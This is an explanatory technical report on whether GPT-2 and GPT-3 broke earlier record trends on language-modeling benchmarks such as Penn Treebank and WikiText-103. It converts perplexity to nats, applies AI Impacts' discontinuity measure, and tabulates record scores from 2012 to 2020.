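# Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke prior trends on language modeling benchmarks

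## The two models, the benchmarks and what counts as a break in trend

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both are language models, programs that predict text, and both set records on standard tests of prediction, some by wide margins. A wide margin doesn't necessarily mean a break in trend, because records on these tests had been improving for years and the two models were much larger than the previous record-holders. A score could be ahead of the trend over time and still be roughly what a model of that size should get. Deciding whether the models broke the trend requires a measure of prediction, some knowledge of what the tests contain, and a rule for how big a jump has to be to count as a break.

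### Next-word prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is likely to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear" but not by "refrigerator".

To score the model, a tester takes real text that the model has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each word that actually came. Suppose the Walden Pond sentence goes on "clear in late summer", and the model gave those four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.61, 2.30, 4.61 and 0.69, and their average is 2.30. That average is the cross-entropy loss. Its unit is the nat (the unit of natural logarithms), here per word, and lower is better. In symbols, for a text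 of $n$ words,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Here $e^{2.30}$ is 10, so the model has a perplexity of 10: on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among ten words. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each step, and the example bears this out. The four probabilities amount to choices among 5, 10, 100 and 2 words, and the geometric mean of those is 10. (One badly predicted word, "late", supplies half of the total loss.)

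A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct word would have a perplexity of 1, while one that assigned equal probability to every word in its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. No model can reach 1 on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* states that if English has $\bar{H}$ bits of unavoidable uncertainty per word, the lowest perplexity any model can achieve is $2^{\bar{H}}$. Researchers can only estimate this minimum.

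Most papers report perplexity, but it is a poor unit for comparing gains. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) pointed out that a 10% drop in perplexity, from 100 to 90, reduces entropy by only 2%, from 6.64 bits to 6.49. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.) He suspected that speech recognition error rates follow entropy more closely than perplexity, but he admitted he had little evidence, and his own experiments could not distinguish between the two.

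Nats are better than perplexity for measuring trends because they treat equal proportional gains equally. A fall in perplexity from 100 to 80 and a fall from 20 to 16 are both reductions of a fifth, or 0.22 nats, but the first is 20 points and the second is 4. Steady progress in nats therefore looks like a slowdown on a plot of perplexity, and a late jump looks smaller than it was. If a record falls from 160 to 80 over seven years and then from 80 to 40 in one step, that step equals three and a half years of the earlier trend in perplexity points, but seven years in nats. Nats are still an imperfect measure, since a tenth of a nat is presumably harder to gain near the lowest achievable loss than far above it.

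### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. It is a Transformer, a neural network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on the positions before it. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on WebText, which they collected from web pages linked on Reddit. They used only links that had received at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. WebText contains just over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They removed Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it.

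GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the GPT-2 design with one change to the attention layers and trained the model on 300 billion tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. About 60% of those tokens came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from an enlarged WebText, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. Including Wikipedia, which GPT-2's training data had left out, made benchmark records harder to track, as explained below.

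In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, other groups trained models of intermediate size, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. OpenAI also trained smaller versions of both models, for a total of four sizes of GPT-2 and eight of GPT-3. Comparing these versions makes it possible to see how much of a score comes from size alone.

Both models predict tokens, but the older records are per word, so the scores need converting. Radford and colleagues added up the log probability of a whole test text and divided by the number of words in it, which gives a per-word figure however the model splits the text into tokens.

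### Trained, zero-shot and few-shot

Before GPT-2, researchers usually set records by training a model on the benchmark's own training text and testing it on a held-out part of the same collection. A variant, fine-tuning, starts with a model already trained on a large general corpus and continues its training on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Some record-holders also used dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps updating its weights on the test text it has already processed. The leaderboard in NLP-progress' *Language modeling* lists several such entries near the top.

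OpenAI did none of this with GPT-2 or GPT-3. In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training on the benchmark's data and no worked examples. On an ordinary prediction benchmark, it just predicts the test text as it processes it. In few-shot testing, the prompt includes some solved examples, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which is as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens it can process at once. One-shot testing allows a single example. The weights don't change in any of these cases, so the model retains nothing from the examples after the prompt ends.

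A zero-shot model is at a disadvantage against models trained on the benchmark, because it hasn't been trained on the benchmark's style, subject matter or formatting quirks. It also has an advantage, because it was trained on far more text than the benchmark supplies, while models that follow the benchmark's rules can train only on the supplied text. A GPT record therefore partly reflects these different training conditions.

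### The four benchmarks

Penn Treebank is the oldest and smallest of the benchmarks. The version that language modelers use consists of Wall Street Journal articles, with about 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared it in 2010 by putting everything in lower case, stripping the punctuation, replacing numbers with the letter N, and replacing all but the 10,000 most frequent words with a placeholder. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) criticizes such text as unrealistic, mainly because it has no long tail of rare words. To do well here, a trained model has to learn a lot from under a million words without memorizing them. A zero-shot model instead has to predict text that looks like nothing on the web. Radford and colleagues found the unknown-word placeholder only 26 times in all of WebText.

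Merity and colleagues built WikiText-103 as a replacement. It holds 28,475 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", about 103 million words. It keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and has a vocabulary of 267,735 words. The test set has only 60 articles. Because the articles are whole, earlier text can help a model predict later words, such as the name of a person introduced two paragraphs before.

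One Billion Word is larger but cruder in one respect: its sentences are in random order, so earlier sentences don't help predict the current one. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, started with 2.9 billion words of news, removed duplicate sentences, and held back 1% of the remaining 829 million or so words. They warned that the benchmark is no use for studying longer context. Doing well on it depends on modeling single sentences of news prose and knowing the news of the time. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) traced the text to a 2011 news crawl and showed that models do worse on it as their training data moves away from that date. A newer model can therefore score worse for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts English.

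The same paper by Chelba and colleagues illustrates the units problem. Their best combination of models lowered perplexity from 67.6 to 43.8, a 35% reduction, which is equivalent to a 10% reduction in cross-entropy.

LAMBADA is a different sort of test. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 short passages from unpublished novels, about 75 words each, and the model has to supply only the last word. In one passage musicians strike up a jig, a courtyard fills with people whirling about, and the narrator's feet begin to tap. The final sentence is "Aside from writing, I've always loved", and the missing word is "dancing". Nobody could get that from the final sentence alone, and Paperno and colleagues made sure of it:

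- They discarded any passage for which one of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more.
- Two people in turn had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage.
- Up to ten more people then saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each, and all of them had to fail.

About one in 25 of the passages that reached human readers was kept. More than 80% of those kept contain the missing word earlier in the passage, and nearly half of the missing words are names, so the task is largely to work out which person or thing the story has returned to. Paperno and colleagues also supplied 203 million words of other novels for training. Their main measure is accuracy, the share of last words a model gets exactly right, though later papers also report perplexity on the last word.

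OpenAI's coverage of the four was patchy:

| Benchmark | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | zero-shot | zero-shot |
| WikiText-103 | zero-shot | not tested |
| One Billion Word | zero-shot | not tested |
| LAMBADA | zero-shot | zero-, one- and few-shot |

Brown and colleagues left out the two middle benchmarks because GPT-3's training data contained the Wikipedia text and much of the news text. They ran Penn Treebank only zero-shot because continuous text does not divide into examples for a prompt. As a result, only two of the four benchmarks have scores for both models, and one of those tests only single words.

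### Measuring a jump in years

This report uses "discontinuity" as defined by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) defines it as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A measure that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. Five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

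AI Impacts remarked that jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology, at least on measures that people care about and work to improve. It later set ten years as the threshold for a "moderate" discontinuity and a hundred for a "large" one. Its own survey suggests that "rare" is a little strong. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 historical trends. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed jumpy, so the share among all trends is probably lower. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She found that about 1.4% of new data points were jumps of a century or more that also stood clearly outside the earlier trend, which is probably her most useful figure for judging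 a single new record. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* independently estimates that around 4 in 50 technologies ever show such a jump, though its author suspected that this was too high. AI Impacts' survey included two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

The measure requires a good deal of judgment about where the earlier trend starts and whether it is linear or exponential. AI Impacts leans toward exponential when the data could fit either. An exponential decline in perplexity is a straight line in nats, so choosing the curve amounts to choosing between perplexity and nats as the unit. The group also wants at least two earlier data points, and it calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the new point clearly departs from an established trend.

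This method is less reliable on new benchmarks. WikiText-103 dates from 2016, so its trend was less than three years old when GPT-2 appeared. To land ten years ahead of that trend, GPT-2 would have needed a gain more than three times as large as all progress on the benchmark since its release, which the lower bound on perplexity might not have allowed. The lack of a ten-year jump there is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress. On LAMBADA, the problem is that a jump is too easy to find. Its creators chose passages that models of the time failed on, so accuracy began near zero. AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure starts from zero because the first real progress always looks enormous.

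### Three separate questions

The AI Impacts measure shows whether the records came earlier than expected from past trends, which matters to anyone who forecasts AI by extending those trends.

A jump of that kind could come entirely from using more compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training). If a laboratory suddenly trains a model with a hundred times the usual compute, the model may beat the old trend by years while scoring exactly what its compute would predict. Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 did better than their compute would predict is therefore a separate question. If they did, that would suggest something new in the models themselves; otherwise, any surprise would be in how much compute was used to train them.

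The models' abilities could also have jumped, and average loss is a poor way to detect such a jump. Suppose one word in every ten thousand is pivotal, such as the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct word from 0.01 to 0.5. Average loss falls by 0.0004 nats per word. Nobody would notice this on a perplexity chart, though the model has gone from almost never giving the answer to giving it half the time.

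## Record scores on Penn Treebank

Of the four benchmarks, Penn Treebank has the longest run of records and is the only one on which OpenAI tested both models on ordinary running text. Researchers lowered the record perplexity from 78.4 in September 2014 to 46.54 in September 2018. GPT-2 lowered it to 35.76 in February 2019, and GPT-3 to 20.50 in May 2020. By most fits of the earlier trend, GPT-2 came one to two years early and GPT-3 another two to four. Neither figure is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. However, these estimates treat all the models as directly comparable, which they aren't.

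### How the record fell before GPT-2

A 5-gram model estimates the probability of each word from how often it followed the previous four words in the training text. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, quotes a perplexity of 141 for such a model on Penn Treebank, and 123.2 for a recurrent neural network with dynamic evaluation. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and carries forward a set of numbers as its memory of earlier words. The best single system of 2012, by Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig, scored 92.0 by combining a recurrent network with a 5-gram model, a topic model and a store of recent words.

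The main obstacle was overfitting. A large network trained on 929,000 words starts to memorize them, and its predictions on new text get worse. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) reduced overfitting in the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells and gates that control what enters and leaves them. Their best ordinary LSTM had a perplexity of 114.5 and only 200 units per layer, because anything larger overfit. They then added dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout had worked badly on recurrent networks, apparently because the noise built up from word to word, so they applied it only to the connections between layers and not to those that carry memory from one word to the next. This let them use 1,500 units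 per layer, which lowered perplexity to 78.4 after a day of training on one graphics processor.

The next few records came from refinements of the same kind. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) extended dropout to the memory connections by dropping the same units at every word of a sequence, and reached 73.4. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) updated the network's memory ten times per word instead of once. The network was made narrower to keep the number of parameters fixed, and the score still improved to 65.4. Later in 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to search for a better recurrent cell, and reached 62.4.

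Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, then returned to a plain LSTM and beat all of these models. Their model, AWD-LSTM, reached a perplexity of 57.3 with 24 million parameters, about a third as many as the 2014 LSTM. The most important change was randomly dropping individual weights in the recurrent connections during training, without which perplexity rose to 68.9. They also averaged the weights over the last part of training. Much of the progress since 2014 therefore came from better ways to train an existing design.

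The remaining gains before GPT-2 depended heavily on adapting to the test text. Merity and colleagues got 52.8 by adding a cache, which raises the probability of words that appeared recently in similar contexts. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) reached 51.1 by applying dynamic evaluation to AWD-LSTM.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, changed the softmax, the final step in which a model turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. A single softmax limits how much those probabilities can vary from context to context. If a model's log probabilities are arranged in a table with one row per context and one column per word, the table's rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns it contains) cannot much exceed the length of the model's word vectors, which was 400 in their baseline. Averaging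 15 softmaxes raised the measured rank to 9,981, close to the maximum of 10,000. Perplexity fell to 54.44, or 47.69 with dynamic evaluation. In September 2018 Chengyue Gong and colleagues added FRAGE, a method that keeps word frequency from distorting the word vectors, and reached 46.54, which Radford and colleagues treated as the previous record.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) | Gain on previous row |
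|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Recurrent network, 5-gram, topics and cache | 9M | 92.0 | 4.52 | |
| Sept 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 66M | 78.4 | 4.36 | 0.16 |
| Dec 2015 | LSTM with dropout on memory too | 66M | 73.4 | 4.30 | 0.07 |
| July 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 23M | 65.4 | 4.18 | 0.12 |
| Nov 2016 | Cell found by automated search | 54M | 62.4 | 4.13 | 0.05 |
| Aug 2017 | AWD-LSTM with cache | 24M | 52.8 | 3.97 | 0.17 |
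| Sept 2017 | AWD-LSTM with dynamic evaluation | 24M | 51.1 | 3.93 | 0.03 |
| Nov 2017 | Mixture of softmaxes with dynamic evaluation | 22M | 47.69 | 3.86 | 0.07 |
| Sept 2018 | FRAGE with dynamic evaluation | 22M | 46.54 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5B | 35.76 | 3.58 | 0.26 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175B | 20.50 | 3.02 | 0.56 |

The table dates each score to the month its paper first appeared, mostly as listed by OpenCodePapers, a leaderboard site. Some of these dates are a little early, because researchers often improve a score in a later revision. For instance, the leaderboard dates a score of 46.34 to August 2017, but the model builds on the mixture of softmaxes, which was first published that November. If that score predates GPT-2, it was the real record, but it beats FRAGE by only 0.004 nats. The table leaves out a few short-lived records and all ensembles, which average the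 predictions of several models.

The record fell by 0.27 nats between November 2016 and November 2017, slightly more than GPT-2 gained in one step, but by only 0.02 nats in the following ten months.

### Turning the jumps into years

Written as a formula for loss, the AI Impacts measure is

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

Here $L$ is the loss in nats, $r$ is the yearly fall in the record loss before the jump, and $\Delta t$ is the time between the two records in years.

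September 2014 to September 2018 is a convenient stretch for estimating $r$. The loss went from 4.362 to 3.840, a fall of 0.522 nats in 4.03 years, so $r$ is about 0.13 nats a year. (In perplexity, that is a cut of about 12% every year.)

GPT-2 improved on FRAGE by $3.840 - 3.577 = 0.263$ nats, or 2.0 years of progress at that rate. It came 0.4 years after FRAGE, so it was about 1.6 years ahead of trend. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by $3.577 - 3.020 = 0.556$ nats, or 4.3 years of progress. It came 1.3 years after GPT-2, which put it another 3.0 years ahead. If the old trend had continued from FRAGE, the record would have reached GPT-2's score in the autumn of 2020 and GPT-3's in January 2025.

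Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's gain as 15 points of perplexity, against 11 for GPT-2. In nats it was more than twice as large.

### What the answer depends on

The estimate of $r$ rests on a handful of records, and the choice of starting point matters a lot.

| Period used for the old trend | Nats per year | GPT-2 ahead of FRAGE's pace | GPT-3 ahead of GPT-2's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (best single system) to FRAGE | 0.11 | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |
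| 2012 (best ensemble) to FRAGE | 0.07 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Sept 2014 to FRAGE | 0.13 | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| Least-squares line through the eight records of 2014–2018 | 0.15 | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Dec 2015 to FRAGE | 0.17 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Nov 2017 to FRAGE | 0.03 | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| Sept 2014 to GPT-2 | 0.18 | | 1.9 years |

(The 2012 rows assume a date in the middle of that year.)

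The second row includes ensembles. Zaremba and colleagues list a score of 72.9 for a 2012 combination of models by Mikolov and Zweig, far better than the 92.0 of the best single system. Their own ensemble of 38 LSTMs reached 68.7 in 2014, and no single model beat that until one scored 65.4 in 2016. With ensembles counted, the record only moved from 72.9 to 65.4 in four years, so the trend is flatter and both GPT models look further ahead of it. Although there is a decent case for counting ensembles, since they did achieve the best scores, averaging dozens of models uses more computation at test time rather than a better model, and most of the later papers compare only single models.

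The row starting in November 2017 is the exception, with GPT-2 nearly meeting the ten-year threshold and GPT-3 easily exceeding it. Ten months is far too short a period to define a trend, particularly just after the fastest year in the series, and one more good paper in 2018 would have changed the result completely. Still, the row raises the possibility that the old line of work had already stalled and that the four-year average overstates its rate of progress. Results after 2019 bear on this possibility.

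How far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend depends on the baseline. It was 4.6 years ahead measured from FRAGE, ignoring GPT-2, and 3.0 years ahead measured from GPT-2. Another possible baseline from the leaderboards is BERT-Large-CAS, which falls between GPT-2 and GPT-3 with a perplexity of 31.34. Measured from there, GPT-3's gain is only 0.42 nats, which puts it 2.2 years ahead.

That last baseline isn't a valid comparison, because its perplexity is per sub-word rather than per word. Wang, Li and Smola (2019), in *Language Models with Transformers*, built BERT-Large-CAS from BERT, a Transformer that Google had already trained on books and Wikipedia. They added LSTM layers, ran an automated search for which of BERT's layers to leave unchanged, and trained the rest on Penn Treebank. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and the same total loss spread over more pieces gives a lower average. In a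 control experiment, the perplexity of the mixture-of-softmaxes LSTM, trained without outside text, fell from 54.44 to 38.04 when they gave it BERT's vocabulary.

The LSTM's two scores allow a rough correction. If it predicted the text equally well under both vocabularies, the scores imply about 1.1 pieces per word. Applying that ratio to BERT-Large-CAS gives a perplexity of about 44 per word, slightly better than FRAGE's and much worse than GPT-2's. The assumption is crude, so the 44 is not very reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that sub-word and word-level scores are not comparable. That warning applies to their own comparison with GPT-2, because Radford and colleagues had converted GPT-2's score to a per-word figure. Wang and colleagues considered the comparison fair because GPT-2 also works on sub-words. Brown and colleagues used GPT-2 as their baseline for GPT-3, which seems right.

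GPT-3's lead over the trend depends on whether the trend includes GPT-2. Including it raises the yearly rate from 2014 from 0.13 to 0.18 nats and shrinks GPT-3's lead from 3.0 years to 1.9. Someone making a forecast in early 2020 would have known about GPT-2 and ought to have used it. But one unusual point at the end of a short series has a large effect on the slope, so including GPT-2's jump makes GPT-3's look more ordinary. It makes sense to include GPT-2 when asking how surprising GPT-3 should have been in 2020, and to exclude it when asking whether the two models together broke the earlier trend.

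How far each model was ahead of the trend also depends on the units. In perplexity points, the record fell by 7.9 a year from 2014 to 2018, which puts GPT-2 just under a year ahead and GPT-3 about eight months ahead. These figures are too low, because the same proportional improvement lowers perplexity by fewer points once the record has already fallen.

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, made his own estimate in 2021 from a chart of Penn Treebank records. He concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, but a modest one, and that ordinary progress would have got there in another one or two years. The worked figure of 3.0 years is higher. The likeliest explanation is that his trend included the records of 2019, as a chart of all records naturally would. Counting GPT-2 in the trend gives 1.9 years. Treating BERT-Large-CAS as a valid record, and running the trend through it, gives 1.0.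 Barnett's range is therefore reasonable as an answer to whether GPT-3 was ahead of a trend that GPT-2 had already steepened, but it understates how far the two models together had moved from the trend of 2014–2018. (The writer Gwern Branwen objected that perplexity was the wrong thing to measure in the first place.)

### A different contest

None of these calculations accounts for the difference in training data between GPT-2 and its predecessors. The single-model records from 2014 to 2018 came from networks trained only on Penn Treebank's 929,000 training words, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web text that was several thousand times as long.

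The old rule left models with so little training text that extra size mostly hurt, and the record-holders shrank from 66 million parameters in 2014 to 22 million in 2018. When Merity and colleagues enlarged AWD-LSTM's word vectors, which took it from 24 to 43 million parameters, perplexity rose from 57.3 to 65.6. The earlier scores measured how well a model learned from a small sample, while GPT-2's score reflects how well a general knowledge of written English carries over to the benchmark's odd format, with some help from software that reversed some of that formatting.

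The Transformer design can't explain the jump by itself. In January 2019, a month before GPT-2, Zihang Dai and colleagues published Transformer-XL, a Transformer built to handle longer contexts. A 24-million-parameter version trained only on Penn Treebank scored 54.5, practically the same as the mixture-of-softmaxes LSTM had managed without dynamic evaluation in 2017. Nor was outside text enough without a sufficiently large model. Radford and colleagues reported scores for all four sizes of GPT-2:

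| GPT-2 version | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Comparable record |
|---|---|---|
| 117M parameters | 65.85 | Recurrent highway network, 2016 (65.4) |
| 345M | 47.33 | Just short of FRAGE, 2018 (46.54) |
| 762M | 40.31 | Ahead of all earlier records |
| 1.5B | 35.76 | Ahead of all earlier records |

GPT-2 would not have set a record on Penn Treebank if OpenAI had stopped at 345 million parameters. Doubling the model from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered its loss by 0.12 nats, or about eleven months of progress on the old trend. How many years GPT-2 was ahead of that trend therefore depended partly on how large a model OpenAI chose to train.

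For a forecaster, GPT-2's departure from the benchmark's customs may not do much to weaken the case for a jump. Someone who wants to know when machines will predict English at a given level has no reason to care whether the best model followed those customs, and GPT-2 gave up a real advantage by not training on Penn Treebank. If the rules were keeping scores down, dropping them is a legitimate way to make progress.

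Because the earlier leading entries used no outside text, the series doesn't show how a large model trained on outside text would have scored in 2016 or 2017. Such a model might have beaten the record then. Some of GPT-2's lead could therefore be progress that had built up over years without appearing in this series, and there is no way to tell how much. Among large models trained on outside text, GPT-2 had no predecessors to define a trend, and GPT-3 had only GPT-2. AI Impacts asks for two earlier data points, so comparing these models alone can't settle whether GPT-3 was ahead of trend.

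### The old contest after GPT-2

Some researchers continued to work under the old rules. In September 2019, seven months after GPT-2, *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) reported a new state-of-the-art perplexity of 44.8 on Penn Treebank with a 24-million-parameter model. An ordinary LSTM combines the current word with the network's previous output only inside the cell. The Mogrifier first uses each to rescale the other, in five or six alternating rounds, so the word's representation already depends on its context when it enters the cell.

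The 44.8 reported by Melis and colleagues is a record only if GPT-2's 35.76 is excluded. They stayed with small datasets because they thought researchers were making up for weak generalization by adding data, and that "simply scaling up will not solve the generalization problem". They also argued that differences between models show more clearly on a small dataset, because size is no longer the limit. That is a sensible defense of using the benchmark to study learning from limited data, which GPT-2's score does not measure.

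Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2021), in *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling*, claimed the next record explicitly for models that use no additional training data. They scored 44.61 with a simplified Mogrifier that had a direct connection from the input word to the output, bypassing the recurrent part. Melis (2022), in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, lowered the record to 42.9. Most of that gain came from better training, which took the same Mogrifier design from 45.0 to 43.3, mainly by averaging its predictions over several random dropout patterns during training. A new recurrent cell lowered the score by another 0.4.

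| Date | Best model trained only on Penn Treebank | Perplexity | Where the 2014–2018 trend would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2018 | FRAGE | 46.54 | 46.5 |
| Sept 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 44.8 | 41 |
| Dec 2021 | Mogrifier with direct connection | 44.61 | 30 |
| Nov 2022 | Mogrifier with new cell | 42.9 | 27 |

From FRAGE to the end of 2022, the loss fell by 0.08 nats in just over four years, or about 0.02 a year, compared with 0.13 a year before FRAGE. At the later rate, GPT-2's gain would have been worth about 13 years of progress, and GPT-3's gain over the Mogrifier record of its time nearly 40. These figures are not discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense, because they are calculated from a rate that nobody could have known in 2019 or 2020.

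Records came more slowly partly because fewer people were trying to set them. Melis remarked that work on purely recurrent models had declined as attention shifted to Transformers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown began in November 2017, fifteen months before GPT-2. There is probably also a limit to what any model of this kind can learn from 929,000 words, and the rapid progress of 2017 may have achieved most of the improvement that was still possible. Melis noted that recurrent networks and Transformers had reached similar perplexities despite their quite different designs, and took this as a sign that learning efficiently from little data would need bigger changes than either offered.

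If that is right, the figure of 1.6 years understates GPT-2's lead over the old approach. It is based on the assumption that small models trained on Penn Treebank would have kept improving at their 2014–2018 pace and reached 35.76 by late 2020, but they were still seven points short at the end of 2022.

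## Record scores on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word

Much of GPT-2's lead on Penn Treebank came from how little training text the benchmark provides for competing models. WikiText-103 provides about 110 times as much, and GPT-2's lead nearly disappears. GPT-2 improved on the WikiText-103 record by 0.05 nats in February 2019, and a model one sixth its size set a new record in April. On One Billion Word, which has even more training text, GPT-2 did far worse than the record. GPT-3 has no score on either benchmark because its training data contained much of their text, but a later family of models gives a fair idea of what it would have scored on WikiText-103.

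### How the WikiText-103 record fell

Merity and colleagues released WikiText-103 in September 2016 without testing a model on it. The first scores came that December, when *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) reported a perplexity of 48.7 for an ordinary LSTM and 40.8 after adding a cache of the previous 2,000 words. A cache suits whole articles because words recur within them. For example, "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on its own Wikipedia page, about 750 times its share of Wikipedia as a whole.

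In the same month, *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) reached 37.2 without a recurrent network. Each layer of the model combines a few neighboring positions, so adding layers lets it use more text for each prediction. The computation at one position doesn't depend on the result at the previous one, so the network can process all the words of a training text at once.

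That record stood for fifteen months. In March 2018, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* reported 33.0 for a faster kind of recurrent network, and Rae, Dyer and colleagues reported 29.2 in *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization*. Rae and colleagues started from a well-tuned plain LSTM that scored 36.4 and changed how it learns rare words. Ordinary training slightly adjusts a word's output weights each time the word appears, so rare words never get good weights. Their "Hebbian" rule also copies part of the network's current internal state into those weights, and copies less as the word becomes familiar. Perplexity on words with fewer than 100 training examples fell from about 9,700 to 5,200, and the overall score fell to 34.3. A cache and a second method of adapting to the test text lowered it to 29.2.

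In September 2018, *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) reported the largest improvement before GPT-2, 0.35 nats, with a 247-million-parameter Transformer that was trained on the benchmark and scored 20.5. The model used longer vectors for common words than for rare ones: 1,024 numbers for each of the 20,000 most frequent words, 256 for the next 40,000, and 64 for the remaining 200,000. This saves parameters and reduces overfitting on rare words. The same Transformer with equal-length vectors and an ordinary softmax scored 24.9, which would also have set a record, but by a much smaller margin.

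In a later version of the paper, Baevski and Auli lowered their score to 18.7 by giving the model more context. The earlier model processed the test text in separate blocks of up to 512 words, so it predicted the first words of each block with almost no preceding text. The later model trained on blocks of 3,072 words and had up to 2,560 words of preceding text for each stretch it predicted. Training took 67 hours on eight graphics processors.

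*Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang et al., January 2019) dealt with the same problem by carrying the network's internal states over from one block to the next. Its 257-million-parameter model scored 18.3, the record GPT-2 had to beat.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Loss (nats per word) | Gain on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | LSTM | | 48.7 | 3.89 | |
| Dec 2016 | LSTM with cache | | 40.8 | 3.71 | 0.18 |
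| Dec 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 229M | 37.2 | 3.62 | 0.09 |
| Mar 2018 | Faster recurrent network | 151M | 33.0 | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| Mar 2018 | LSTM with Hebbian memory, cache and test-time adaptation | | 29.2 | 3.37 | 0.12 |
| Sept 2018 | Baevski and Auli's Transformer | 247M | 20.5 | 3.02 | 0.35 |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL | 257M | 18.3 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5B | 17.48 | 2.86 | 0.05 |
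| Apr 2019 | Transformer-XL with dynamic evaluation | 257M | 16.4 | 2.80 | 0.06 |
| Sept 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8.3B | 10.8 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17B | 10.2 | 2.32 | 0.06 |

The table uses Baevski and Auli's first score. With 18.7 in its place, their step grows to 0.45 nats and Transformer-XL's shrinks to 0.02.

### Was GPT-2 ahead of the trend?

From the gated convolutional network to Transformer-XL, the record loss fell by 0.71 nats in just over two years, or about 0.35 nats a year. GPT-2 came five weeks after Transformer-XL and lowered the loss by another 0.05 nats, which is about seven weeks of progress at that rate. By AI Impacts' measure, GPT-2 was therefore a couple of weeks ahead of trend, but the trend is too rough for that to count as a lead.

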